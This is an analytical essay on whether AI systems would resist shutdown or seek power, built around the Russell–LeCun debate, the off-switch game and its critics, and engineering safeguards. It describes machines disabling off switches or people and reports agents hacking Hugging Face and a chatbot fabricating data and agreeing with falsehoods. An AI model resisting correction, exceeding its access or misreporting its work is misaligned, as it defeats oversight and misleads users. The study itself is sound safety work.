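Tarsney concluded that the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever an agent wants. It predicts much less where many parties are strong, and where seeking power is dangerous and means giving up other things, such as a quiet life. This partly explains why Russell and Zador talked past each other. Zador was thinking of a robot among people who could fight back, while Russell worried more about machines that people could not fight.

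J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, was more sceptical about survival. In a passage that Clark quotes, he concluded that "we should not give better than even odds" that a randomly chosen agent will make choices that promote its own survival. Clark answers that if a goal takes time to achieve, being shut down before then makes success less likely, whatever other agents might have wanted. This is correct, and it is the general form of Russell's coffee argument. But Clark concedes to Gallow that if we know the direction of a motive but not its size, we have "an incentive, not a prediction". For example, the coffee robot with a 0.5 percent chance of shutdown has a reason to disable the person, but a slightly stronger reason not to.

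Tarsney points out that even a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

### Counting sheep

Tarsney's paper is partly a response to Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which criticised the theorems. Thorstad widens his criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), where he separates claims that correspond closely to the usefulness, pursuit and catastrophe claims. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish his version of the catastrophe claim, which is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue goals such as power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

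Thorstad argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful, since agents have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Believers in the catastrophe claim often reply that machines will be misaligned and so will lack such scruples. He answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He thinks a catastrophe requires a machine that cares so little about disempowering humans that its other goals easily outweigh that concern.

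Thorstad argues that the known failures fall far short of that, and that many involve very simple systems. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys themselves and kept collecting them while ignoring the chests. It is fair to ask for better evidence than this before concluding that catastrophe is likely. But Thorstad shows only that the arguments leave that conclusion unproved, not that the chance of catastrophe is low.

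His first objection to Turner's theorem is that it is about avoiding shutdown, whereas the catastrophe claim is about disempowering humanity. A machine could avoid shutdown to keep saving whales. This is a strong objection to anyone who uses the theorem to predict a takeover, but it does not support LeCun's earlier claim that machines would have no reason to preserve themselves.

A more damaging objection is that the result depends on how the endings are counted. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that a machine can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. In the example with four endings, suppose that instead of switching off, the robot can enter a sleep mode with 97 states and stay in whichever gives the most reward. There are now 100 possible endings, 97 of them in sleep mode. By the reasoning that made shutdown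 best for one reward function in four, sleep is now best for 97 in 100. Replacing shutdown with sleep changes nothing that matters to the people in the office, yet a robot that would probably have resisted shutdown will now probably enter sleep mode.

Thorstad says that either we can make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated machine would see that all those states amount to the same thing. He has some sympathy with the second answer, which is surely right. But in that case the number of states is not a good guide to what a machine would do, and the figure of one in four depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

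Tarsney's argument for survival handles this example better because it compares sets of options without counting them. If a machine that stays awake can still enter Dreamland later, staying awake gives it every option Dreamland offers and more. Thorstad's 2026 paper does not address this argument.

His last objection is that knowing what an agent would do if we shuffled its values tells us little about the agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he puts on those two outcomes, he would rob her, and if we add blackmail and murder to the possible outcomes, many more swaps would make him a criminal. None of this makes him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, a machine whose training has reliably taught it not to resist shutdown isn't likely to resist just because most rearrangements of its rewards favour staying on. Turner and colleagues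 had partly anticipated this. They wrote that without other information we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power, but that we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

After these criticisms, the thesis needs evidence about the goals that training actually gives machines. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (October 2026), a study of a language model at different stages of its training, similarly concludes that the philosophical critics "change the empirical burden" without removing the safety concern.

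### A robot with only one goal

Thorstad's point about having many goals applies to Russell's argument. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that even if staying on helps an agent with one of its goals, it may not help with all of them together. Showing that a machine will resist shutdown therefore requires saying what else it values and how much. A robot that wants to bring coffee and also wants to respect people's wishes might do best by stopping when they ask.

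Russell can reply that he never said otherwise. His robot gets its reward only from the coffee, so it has no other goals to weigh. He and Norvig make the same stipulation in their textbook about a chess machine that blackmails its opponent or hijacks extra computing power. In a passage that Clark quotes, they call such behaviour "a logical consequence of defining winning as the sole objective for the machine".

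With that stipulation, the coffee argument goes through whenever the risk of shutdown hinders the robot's objective more than preventing shutdown would. So LeCun was wrong if he meant that a machine needs a built-in instinct for self-preservation to have a reason to preserve itself. Russell was wrong to say that the robot must counter every risk, and he had no proof that it would kill. None of the theorems bears on his further claim that people who follow the standard model are building machines with this kind of single-minded objective, because that claim is about what engineers do.

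## Would designers simply build in safeguards?

Russell's coffee robot has no objective except getting coffee. LeCun's strongest reply was that no competent engineer would build such a thing. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he wrote that the behaviours Russell feared were "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". He compared Russell's worry to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but he saw no reason why we would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. He added that if the terms in the objective somehow failed, people could correct the objective, attack the machine physically, or send a specialised machine to stop it.

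LeCun's argument about safeguards is better than the one about survival instincts because it can hold even if Russell's mathematics is correct. It requires only that good enough safeguards exist and that people will install them.

### How large a penalty?

The simplest safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the robot's score for disabling anyone. In the coffee model, with a 5 percent chance of shutdown, disabling the person first was worth 0.9801 and going straight for the coffee was worth 0.9405, so with any penalty above 0.0396 the robot leaves the person alone. LeCun is right that this safeguard is simple and that it works.

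But it works only for that reward and that risk, as other cases show:

| Reward for the coffee | Chance of shutdown | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.0396 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.9306 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 39.6 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 930.6 |

If the office manager later forgets about the penalty and multiplies the reward for coffee by a thousand so that the robot puts it ahead of other errands, the robot again has a reason to disable the person.

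A penalty of a million for injuring someone could stop the robot from working at all. A robot that moves around an office always has some chance of hurting someone. If the penalty applies to every injury, a one-in-a-million chance of knocking somebody over lowers the robot's expected score by 1. That cancels the 1 point it gets for fetching a cup of coffee, so it gains nothing by leaving its cupboard. The designer has to pick a smaller penalty that still deters harm, which means deciding how much risk to people a cup of coffee justifies.

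A penalty also covers only the harms someone listed. If the robot loses points for disabling the person but not for locking the kitchen door, it can lock the door. If the designer adds doors to the list, the robot can hide the remote control. Mallah had this problem in mind when he said there were too many caveats to write into an objective.

The comparison with brakes leaves out this difficulty. A safeguard on a machine that plans has to hold up while the machine searches for the best plan the safeguard allows. Brakes only have to be able to stop the wheels, because a car doesn't look for ways around them. The history of cars also gives LeCun's argument little support. He mentioned in the same thread that early cars had no seat belts, and their designers, who weren't stupid, sold cars for decades before belts became standard.

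### Rossi's priorities

Rossi took a milder view. She wanted a coffee robot to have "guidelines and priorities to constrain its freedom", but she admitted that value alignment was still a research challenge and expected work on it to advance alongside the machines.

The word "priorities" suggests a ranking, which avoids the trouble with the thousandfold reward. If people's safety ranks above coffee, no amount of coffee can outweigh a life. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) develops a design like this, which ranks deference to people and a working off switch above the task. Nayebi counts the switch as working if the machine ends up off whenever it waits and the person says "off". This is better than a list of forbidden acts because it rules out the locked door and the hidden remote control without having to list them.

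A strict ranking can also keep the robot in its cupboard, if any reduction in the risk to people outranks any amount of coffee. Nayebi's design should suffer less from this, since its highest priorities are about control, not every possible injury. But a working switch is little protection if the robot has persuaded the person never to press it, which is one of the quieter options Clark described. To prevent that, a designer has to say which kinds of persuasion are improper, and people disagree about that.

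Safeguards can also make a machine less useful. Thorstad cites work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives, so they would have no reason to resist shutdown. In one small game, an agent collects coins for two moves, or for five if it first presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button because it can then collect more coins. The neutral agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, and would still do so if the long game offered a thousand times as many coins. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax. Companies may not accept it, especially if their competitors don't, so they could leave out a safeguard even if they understood it well.

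### Facebook's wrong objective

LeCun next argued that designers could correct a machine that behaved badly by adding new terms to its objective, and that one would have to be "rather incompetent" not to include a way of doing so. His example was Facebook, his employer, which had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends over those that came directly from publishers.

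Russell replied that this "makes my point for me". He argued that Facebook had changed the objective because it was the wrong one. LeCun had said that only very stupid people would put a wrong objective into a super-powerful machine, but Russell said that Facebook's platform, although not especially clever, was super-powerful because it reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since bad side effects had emerged and people had taken measures against them, for instance by making clickbait unprofitable.

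Both men were partly right. Facebook's engineers were among the best in the world, and they gave a badly chosen objective to a system that billions of people used, which disproves the claim that only fools make this mistake. They also corrected it, so a wrong objective need not be permanent.

We can't learn much from either half about a machine that can resist correction. Facebook's software chose posts, had no model of the engineers who might replace its objective, and could not have stopped them. By contrast, if someone is about to reprogram the coffee robot to fetch tea, it will bring no more coffee, which by its current objective is as bad as being switched off. Every number in the coffee model therefore stays the same, including the 1 percent risk above which disabling the person becomes worthwhile.

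Russell did argue that the corporation that owned the software could resist. It was itself built to maximise profit, he wrote, and this "means we cannot switch it off". Facebook made the changes LeCun described when it decided to, so the example is little evidence of what happens when outsiders want a correction and the owner doesn't.

LeCun thought machines would be easier to correct than people, because engineers can "physically modify their firmware". For smaller adjustments, he wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave as parents teach children. The comparison is useful, but parents do most of their teaching while they are much stronger than the child, and they hope it has worked by the time the child can ignore them. Handlers would likewise have to finish the important lessons before the machine could prevent them. Children also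 have a desire for social acceptance, which LeCun himself mentioned, but a machine would have it only if somebody built it in.

His comparison with laws has a similar weakness, since people obey laws partly because the police are stronger than any one person. Bengio suggested giving machines a learned sense of what is harmful, which he hoped would cope better with unforeseen cases than fixed rules do. He wanted to treat companies the same way, fining them for hurting the common good even when they had broken no explicit law. A learned sense of harm would deal with the locked kitchen door, provided the machine had learned it correctly.

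### Viruses and police

If correction failed, LeCun argued, people could attack a superintelligent machine because it would still need hardware and electricity. He compared this to a virus killing someone far more intelligent than itself. He has a point about the largest systems, since a big data centre uses as much electricity as a city and is hard to hide. But people would have to know that the machine had gone wrong, know where it was running, and be able to manage without it. The virus is also a poor example for his argument, since viruses are dangerous mainly because they copy themselves and spread before anyone notices, which software can do and people can't.

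LeCun's last safeguard was a second machine designed only to neutralise the first. He said that it would win every time if it had similar computing resources, "because specialized machines always beat general ones". That was a reasonable generalisation from chess engines, but general language models have since replaced many specialised programs for translating, summarising and answering questions. Stopping a rogue machine is also a broad task, because the rogue might break into computers, persuade people or hire them, and the second machine would have to understand all of this. The second machine would also need an objective specifying which machines to stop, so it reintroduces the problem it was supposed to solve.

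Bengio, who had doubts about this idea in 2019, is now working on a version of it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, in June 2025 he launched LawZero, an organisation in Montreal with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero is building an AI system that is meant to be honest and can serve as a guardrail for other systems, whereas other companies train theirs to act and persuade. A system that only judges what others propose needs no weapons, which removes Russell's most obvious objection to LeCun's police, though it could still have blind spots.

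LeCun might answer that no single safeguard has to be perfect, because he proposed several. If each of four safeguards fails one time in ten, and they fail independently, all four fail only once in 10,000. But the failures might well have a common cause. A machine able to get around the terms in its objective is more likely than most to foresee that people will try to correct it, cut its power or send another machine. If each of the other three safeguards fails half the time once the first has failed, all four fail once in 80, so having several is much safer than having one but is only a weak reason to stop worrying.

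### A robot that is unsure what people want

Three years before he argued with LeCun, Russell co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which set out his alternative. It cites Del Prado's interview with LeCun as an example of the view that a machine won't resist shutdown unless someone programs it to. The paper supports Russell's position that a machine built on the standard model usually has a reason to resist, then examines what would remove that reason.

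In the game, a robot is considering an action. It can act immediately without asking the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows how good the action is.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70 percent chance of being worth 1 to the person and a 30 percent chance of being worth −2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. If the robot waits, the person will approve the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7. The robot has a reason to keep its off switch working because waiting gains 0.6, the expected harm that the person prevents.

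The coffee robot had no such reason, because in that model the person switched it off with a fixed probability, whether or not fetching coffee was a good idea. Being switched off therefore gave the robot no information about its plan, whereas in the off-switch game it is evidence that the plan was bad. An earlier paper by Nate Soares and colleagues had tried to make a machine accept shutdown by adding terms to its objective. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Uncertainty does better because it gives the robot a positive incentive to be supervised.

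The robot has no reason to wait if it is certain of the action's value. If it is sure that the action is worth 1, it gets 1 by acting and at most 1 by waiting. Waiting is worse if there is any chance that the person will wrongly stop it.

An unsure robot can benefit from waiting for approval even when its supervisor is surprisingly unreliable. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.7(1 − *e*) − 0.6*e*, or 0.7 − 1.3*e*, which is more than 0.1 until *e* reaches about 46 percent. The paper also gives a case in which the robot shouldn't wait, where a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

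Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated what a robot gains by waiting when its beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain is σ²*r* − |μ|*c*, where *r* measures how much more likely the person is to approve as the action gets better, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore gains more from waiting when it is more uncertain, and less when it has a strong opinion about the action and the person often disagrees.

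Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be useless. In the paper's simulations, the robot lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from. This is awkward for Russell, since a capable machine will have many.

### What the critics found

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a gap in their game, which makes the person the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn what the person wants by reading their email might do best to disable the off switch, read the email and then decide.

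Another problem is that a confident robot can do better by not consulting a human whose answers are even slightly unreliable. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses Russell's example of Rob, a digital assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is 90 percent sure she would want it. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answers are perfectly reliable, since the booking is worth 45 on average when she wants it. If more than about 1.2 percent of her answers are misleading, because Rob misheard her or she wasn't honest with herself, Rob does better not to ask. For any rate of misleading answers above zero, Rob could be confident enough that not asking is the better choice.

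Neth accepts that Rob is being reasonable, since it is probably right about the hotel, provided it began with sensible beliefs about what Alice might want. But Russell's proposal was attractive because designers didn't have to specify people's preferences correctly. If the robot defers only when its initial beliefs are right, designers have to specify those beliefs correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard.

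MIRI's objection is similar. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with a machine that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. As Russell recommends, the machine is uncertain about what we want, but its uncertainty is limited to the colour. Uncertainty helps only if the truth is among the possibilities the machine considers. As the machine learns, it also has less reason to ask us, whether or not it is converging on the right answer.

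Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, concluded from errors like these that we should want an advanced system to obey a shutdown command even if its model of our preferences is wrong, because the first version will probably contain mistakes. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the article, reports Carey's suggestion of relying on something easier to get right, such as one small module that engineers have verified. This suggestion is closer to the brakes LeCun describes than to Russell's proposal for a robot that is uncertain about our preferences.

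The original game also lasts only one round. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, considered a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot concludes that the first action was bad, but it stays on because it has 99 rounds left to learn about the second. They fixed this by letting the person answer "wait", meaning that the robot should drop the proposal without shutting down. They also noted that asking takes up people's time. A household robot that takes this into account will sometimes act without asking, rather than seek permission before rinsing each plate. Freedman and Gleave found their robots' failures somewhat reassuring, since the robots mostly paused or looked for more information and were unlikely to carry out a plan that the person had just rejected.

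The most interesting criticism comes from Russell's own group. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with Russell as a co-author, dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion program was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

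| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should say yes only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one. So even a perfectly helpful machine, working for a perfectly rational person, will sometimes bypass its off switch.

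If the assistant could tell the person everything it knew, it could safely leave the decision to the person. But Garber and colleagues proved that limited communication, or giving the person more information, can make the assistant defer less. This matters because the machines Russell worries about would know a great deal that we don't.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result has a more basic gap, because it assumes a machine that is already trying to serve a person's interests, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. The paper proposes a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts shutdown without trying to prevent or cause it.

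Together, the criticisms show that uncertainty doesn't guarantee a working off switch, but they don't show that uncertainty is useless. Suppose the action in the first example has only a 10 percent chance of being good, and the robot wrongly believes the chance is 70 percent. It still waits, and the person usually stops it. A robot that made the same mistake and treated its estimate as final would go ahead. Russell's robot can therefore be badly wrong about what people want and still do what they say, as long as it isn't too confident.

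### Objective-driven AI

LeCun has since described the kind of machine he would build, which he now calls objective-driven AI. He set out the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. According to Demin's *Objective-Driven AI*, notes on a 2023 lecture, the system uses a model of the world to predict the results of its actions and searches for the actions that would best achieve its objective. It does this while running, not only during training. In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) promised machines that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe".

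Objective-driven systems differ considerably from the machines he defended in 2019, when he told Russell that AI systems carry out their tasks with no regard to the objective used to train them. They use their objective every time they act. If such a system's model of the world includes the off switch, and the system has some way to protect the switch, then by Russell's argument it would try to stay on. Safety therefore depends on the objective and the guardrails.

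LeCun's 2022 paper put the most basic part of the objective in a module called the intrinsic cost, which the system tries to keep low over the long run. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes his examples of drives that engineers could hard-wire there. A robot might feel good when it stands up, when it perceives joy in nearby people, or when it has a full supply of energy, which LeCun labelled "hunger/satiety". He had once told the BBC that nobody would give robots drives such as hunger. The drive to perceive joy in people, which was meant to produce empathy, could lead a robot to make them better off, but it could also lead it to drug them or spend its time with people who smile a lot.

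In June 2023 LeCun told The Hub (2023) that making AI safe was an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe. He said he had a potential solution, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." A few sentences later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." His admission that the solution is untested is more persuasive than his confidence in it. He also said that people wouldn't build such machines if they couldn't make them safe, just as they abandoned nuclear-powered cars as too dangerous. But the danger of a nuclear-powered car was obvious in advance. The builders of a capable AI system might not notice the danger, or might disagree about it while a competitor went ahead.

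LeCun gave his fullest statement on guardrails in August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton had said that AI would need something like maternal instincts. Telecom Live's *Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun agrees with 'Godfather of AI'* (2025) reports that LeCun agreed with Hinton on LinkedIn. According to Crest Africa, LeCun would hard-wire AI systems so that they could act only "towards completing objectives we give them, subject to guardrails". His two main guardrails were submission to humans and empathy, and he also included simpler ones such as "don't run people over".

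The first half of that formula rules out very little, since a coffee robot that disables someone on the way to the kitchen is completing the objective we gave it. Safety therefore depends on the guardrails. Engineers could probably write a decent rule against running people over. Submission is harder, because people give conflicting orders and someone has to decide whom the machine obeys. Empathy is close to what Russell and Rossi meant by value alignment. LeCun has said where in the machine the safeguards should go, but he has mostly renamed the problem of how to build the difficult ones.

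If guardrails check each plan before the machine acts, engineers can inspect them and add new ones without retraining the whole system, but their reliability depends on the machine's predictions. Suppose the world model mistakes one dangerous plan in a thousand for a safe one. The machine will probably reject any single dangerous plan, but if it considers 10,000 of them, about ten will pass. If the dangerous plans are also the quickest, it will choose one of those ten. Better planning makes this problem worse unless the predictions improve too.

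Russell's idea of making the machine uncertain about its objective could help here, and LeCun's design doesn't rule it out. LeCun already wants the machine to learn part of its objective from people. If the machine treated what it had learned as a guess, it would have a reason to ask about a plan that its guardrails barely allowed. Russell and LeCun still disagree about whether the machine should ever treat its objective as settled.

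LeCun has left Meta to pursue the idea at his own company, AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he explained the move at a conference in July 2026 and called language models a dead end. In October, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said in Seoul that developing AI was safer than building jets, given proper safety standards.

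That month LeCun also applied his argument about safeguards to a real case. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

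LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes. But in 2019 he dismissed as fantasy the idea that people smart enough to build superintelligent machines would be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards. OpenAI's agents were not superintelligent, but their builders were plainly very capable, and by his own account the safeguards were horribly designed.

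## Would a truly intelligent machine know what we mean?

LeCun relied on engineers to put safeguards into a machine. Other critics think that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what its instructions meant. If someone asked it to fix the climate, they argue, it would know that the person didn't want everyone to die.

Melanie Mitchell made this argument in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), published in *The New York Times* shortly after Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out. She quoted his example of a climate control system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. She thought the example assumed an unlikely machine, one with better social skills than any person but no common sense. In her view, human intelligence is tightly integrated, so its reasoning can't be separated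 from emotions, desires and a sense of self. She expected the same of any generally intelligent machine. Its objectives would develop along with its other abilities as it lived among people, and its common sense and values would temper how it pursued them. She admitted that she couldn't prove this.

She drew on Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". People can't use the calculations their neurons perform to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking machine might likewise be unable to use the speed of its own circuits. He anticipated language models well, since for years they did sums badly while running on chips that perform trillions of them a second. But this limit offers little protection, because AI systems now write and run a program when they need a sum done, just as a person who adds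 slowly can use a calculator.

### King Midas and the climate machine

Mitchell and Russell debated in February 2021 on *The Rise of Thinking Machines Debate*, an episode of the Munk Debates podcast. Russell argued that the pursuit of "true AI" is one of the great existential risks people now face, and Mitchell disagreed. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a listener's account, Mitchell mainly argued that if a machine burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task, it would lack common sense that even humans have, so calling its intelligence superhuman would be a mistake. Russell answered that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as easily as beneficial ones, and that it is very hard to capture what we mean by "good" in an objective written in advance.

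According to the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body on whose council Mitchell sat, Russell also compared King Midas's wish to the objective of maximising clicks on a web page. Both leave out everything else that matters. Mitchell replied that superintelligence was a long way off, and that surveillance and biased or untrustworthy systems deserved more attention.

In Ovid's version of the Midas story, the god Bacchus understands the wish perfectly well. He is sorry that Midas has not asked for something better, but gives him the golden touch anyway. Similarly, a machine might be able to work out what people want without being built to act on it.

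Suppose the climate machine has two plans. Replacing power stations would remove 80 percent of the excess carbon dioxide, and the machine correctly predicts that 90 percent of people would accept it. Killing everyone would remove 100 percent, and nobody would accept it. If the machine scores plans only by the percentage removed, killing everyone wins by 100 to 80. If it multiplies that percentage by the share of people who would accept the plan, replacing power stations wins by 72 to 0. The machine understands people equally well in both cases, but in the first its understanding doesn't protect anyone. It may even make things worse, because a machine that expects objections has a reason to keep its plan secret.

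Russell had already used this distinction in 2019 against Rodney Brooks, who thought that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replied that the program might well be aware of the problems, but they would be "none of its concern". He compared a machine's goal to the destination of a self-driving car. A car that gets better at driving won't start refusing addresses divisible by 17.

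That is a good answer to Brooks, but it assumes that people will enter a general machine's goal the way a passenger enters an address, which Mitchell denied. She was partly right. A language model picked up its habits of treating people from human writing and from people's judgements of its answers, rather than from an objective that someone typed in. However, learning from people does not guarantee sharing their aims. A commenter on the listener's account pointed out that people may find that their desires conflict with the ones their parents hoped to give them, and keep their own.

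### Two meanings of "intelligent"

The listener thought that Russell and Mitchell were using "intelligence" in different senses. Russell meant the capacity to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly or helpful. Her usage may be nearer to ordinary English, since few people would call a company intelligent just for pursuing a short-sighted goal very effectively.

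Her definition leaves the problem unsettled. If a machine that burns up the universe is not truly intelligent, then the danger is a powerful machine that isn't truly intelligent, and we still need to know whether anybody could build one.

But Mitchell also made the empirical claim that broad ability doesn't come without common sense and human values. The part about common sense is plausible, because a machine would struggle to outmanoeuvre people if it couldn't predict their reactions. We therefore probably don't need to fear a machine that can defeat armies but can't understand a plain request. She gave much less support for the part about values. It is possible to understand what people want without sharing their values, as con artists do when they use that understanding to rob their victims.

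### Pinker's version

In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker called stories like that of the climate machine "self-refuting". He said they assume people gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but imbecilic enough to cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He argued that intelligence includes interpreting a speaker's intentions and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals.

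He defended this view in his conversation with Russell on the Future of Life Institute podcast in June 2020. Like LeCun and Zador in *Scientific American*, he argued in part that intelligence does not bring an urge to dominate.

Pinker then addressed the argument that their article had left out. He said it was a fallacy to infer that a machine with any goal must maximise its own survival "at all costs". As counterexamples, he offered his iPhone, which does nothing to stop him from dropping it in the toilet, and the bee, which dies when it stings. The phone is a poor example because it doesn't plan. The bee is a better one because it does sacrifice itself, but Bostrom had said only that an agent would value survival as far as it served the agent's goal, and a bee that dies defending its colony fits that description.

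Pinker's case also contains a tension. He argued that a clever machine need not want power, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". By the same principle, a clever machine need not want to do what we meant. Mitchell avoids this difficulty because she doubts that goals and intelligence can be separated so neatly. The two critics therefore reject Russell's conclusion for conflicting reasons. Russell himself complained that Pinker used "intelligent" to mean always behaving as we would wish.

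Pinker objected that the frightening stories all involve a machine with a single goal, when even a car is designed with several: its designers want it to go fast, but they also install brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Russell called this a red herring. However many goals a machine has, together they amount to a ranking of possible futures, and the danger comes from whatever the ranking omits. Nobody's list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, because nobody proposes to change it, but plenty of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Pinker's example of the catalytic converter helps Russell's case. American manufacturers made it standard only in the mid-1970s, after decades of designing cars to do many things without accounting for exhaust pollution.

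Pinker also trusted engineers to "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control of anything. Russell answered that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still sold it with an arithmetic fault. (He remembered the fault as one in multiplication, but it was in division.) A machine that understands people would be even harder to test, since it might know what the testers hoped to see.

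The best evidence for Pinker's confidence is historical. He wrote that deaths in industry, transport and the home have fallen by more than 95 percent from their twentieth-century peaks, as governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things could fail, which is what he was doing. Pinker agreed about the culture, but thought the example of a machine curing cancer by giving everybody tumours was too absurd to be worth warning engineers about. It is absurd as a forecast, but Russell was using such examples to test proposed objectives, much as philosophers test a definition of goodness by looking for a case where it gives the wrong answer.

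Pinker and Russell disagreed less than they seemed to. Pinker granted that a "super-optimizer" with one goal would be a menace, and that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of the AI community. Russell said he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He expected early warnings, after which people would either restrict the technology or work out how to make it safe. This was much milder than what he had told *Vanity Fair*.

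### What language models do with what they know

In 2020 Pinker and Russell could both still complain that machines didn't understand simple requests. Pinker said that if you asked for nearby fast food restaurants that were not McDonald's, you got a list of McDonald's. Russell said he just smiled when people told him that making deep learning systems a thousand times larger would make them more intelligent than humans.

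In a December 2022 column for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, Mitchell recalls an old computer with a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". If she typed something that produced an error, she could type DWIM and the machine would guess what she had intended, often correctly. Chatbots now do this for almost any request in ordinary language. Mitchell and Pinker were largely right that broadly capable machines would be good at working out what people mean.

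It is less clear whether such machines act on what they have worked out, and Mitchell herself gave a telling example. In *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, a July 2025 column for *Science*, she described a colleague who asked Anthropic's model Claude to collect some data from a website. Claude wrote a program to download the data and returned perfectly formatted results, all of them made up. When he asked why, it apologised and stated the rule it had just broken, that it should "never present fabricated data as if it were scraped from actual sources".

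This is a single anecdote, and the model's later apology does not show that the rule played any part in its processing while it was inventing the data. Some failures to follow instructions also have more mundane explanations. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation with Mitchell, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed her example of ChatGPT drawing an elephant in a room that was supposed to have none and telling her there was no elephant. The chatbot had passed the job to a separate image generator and couldn't see the picture.

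Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher provided firmer evidence in a study published in *Nature*. They retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026). The warm versions made 10 to 30 percent more mistakes on subjects such as medical advice and historical facts, according to Neuroscience News' *"Warm" AI Chatbots Are More Likely to Lie*. They were also 40 percent more likely to agree with a user's false statements.

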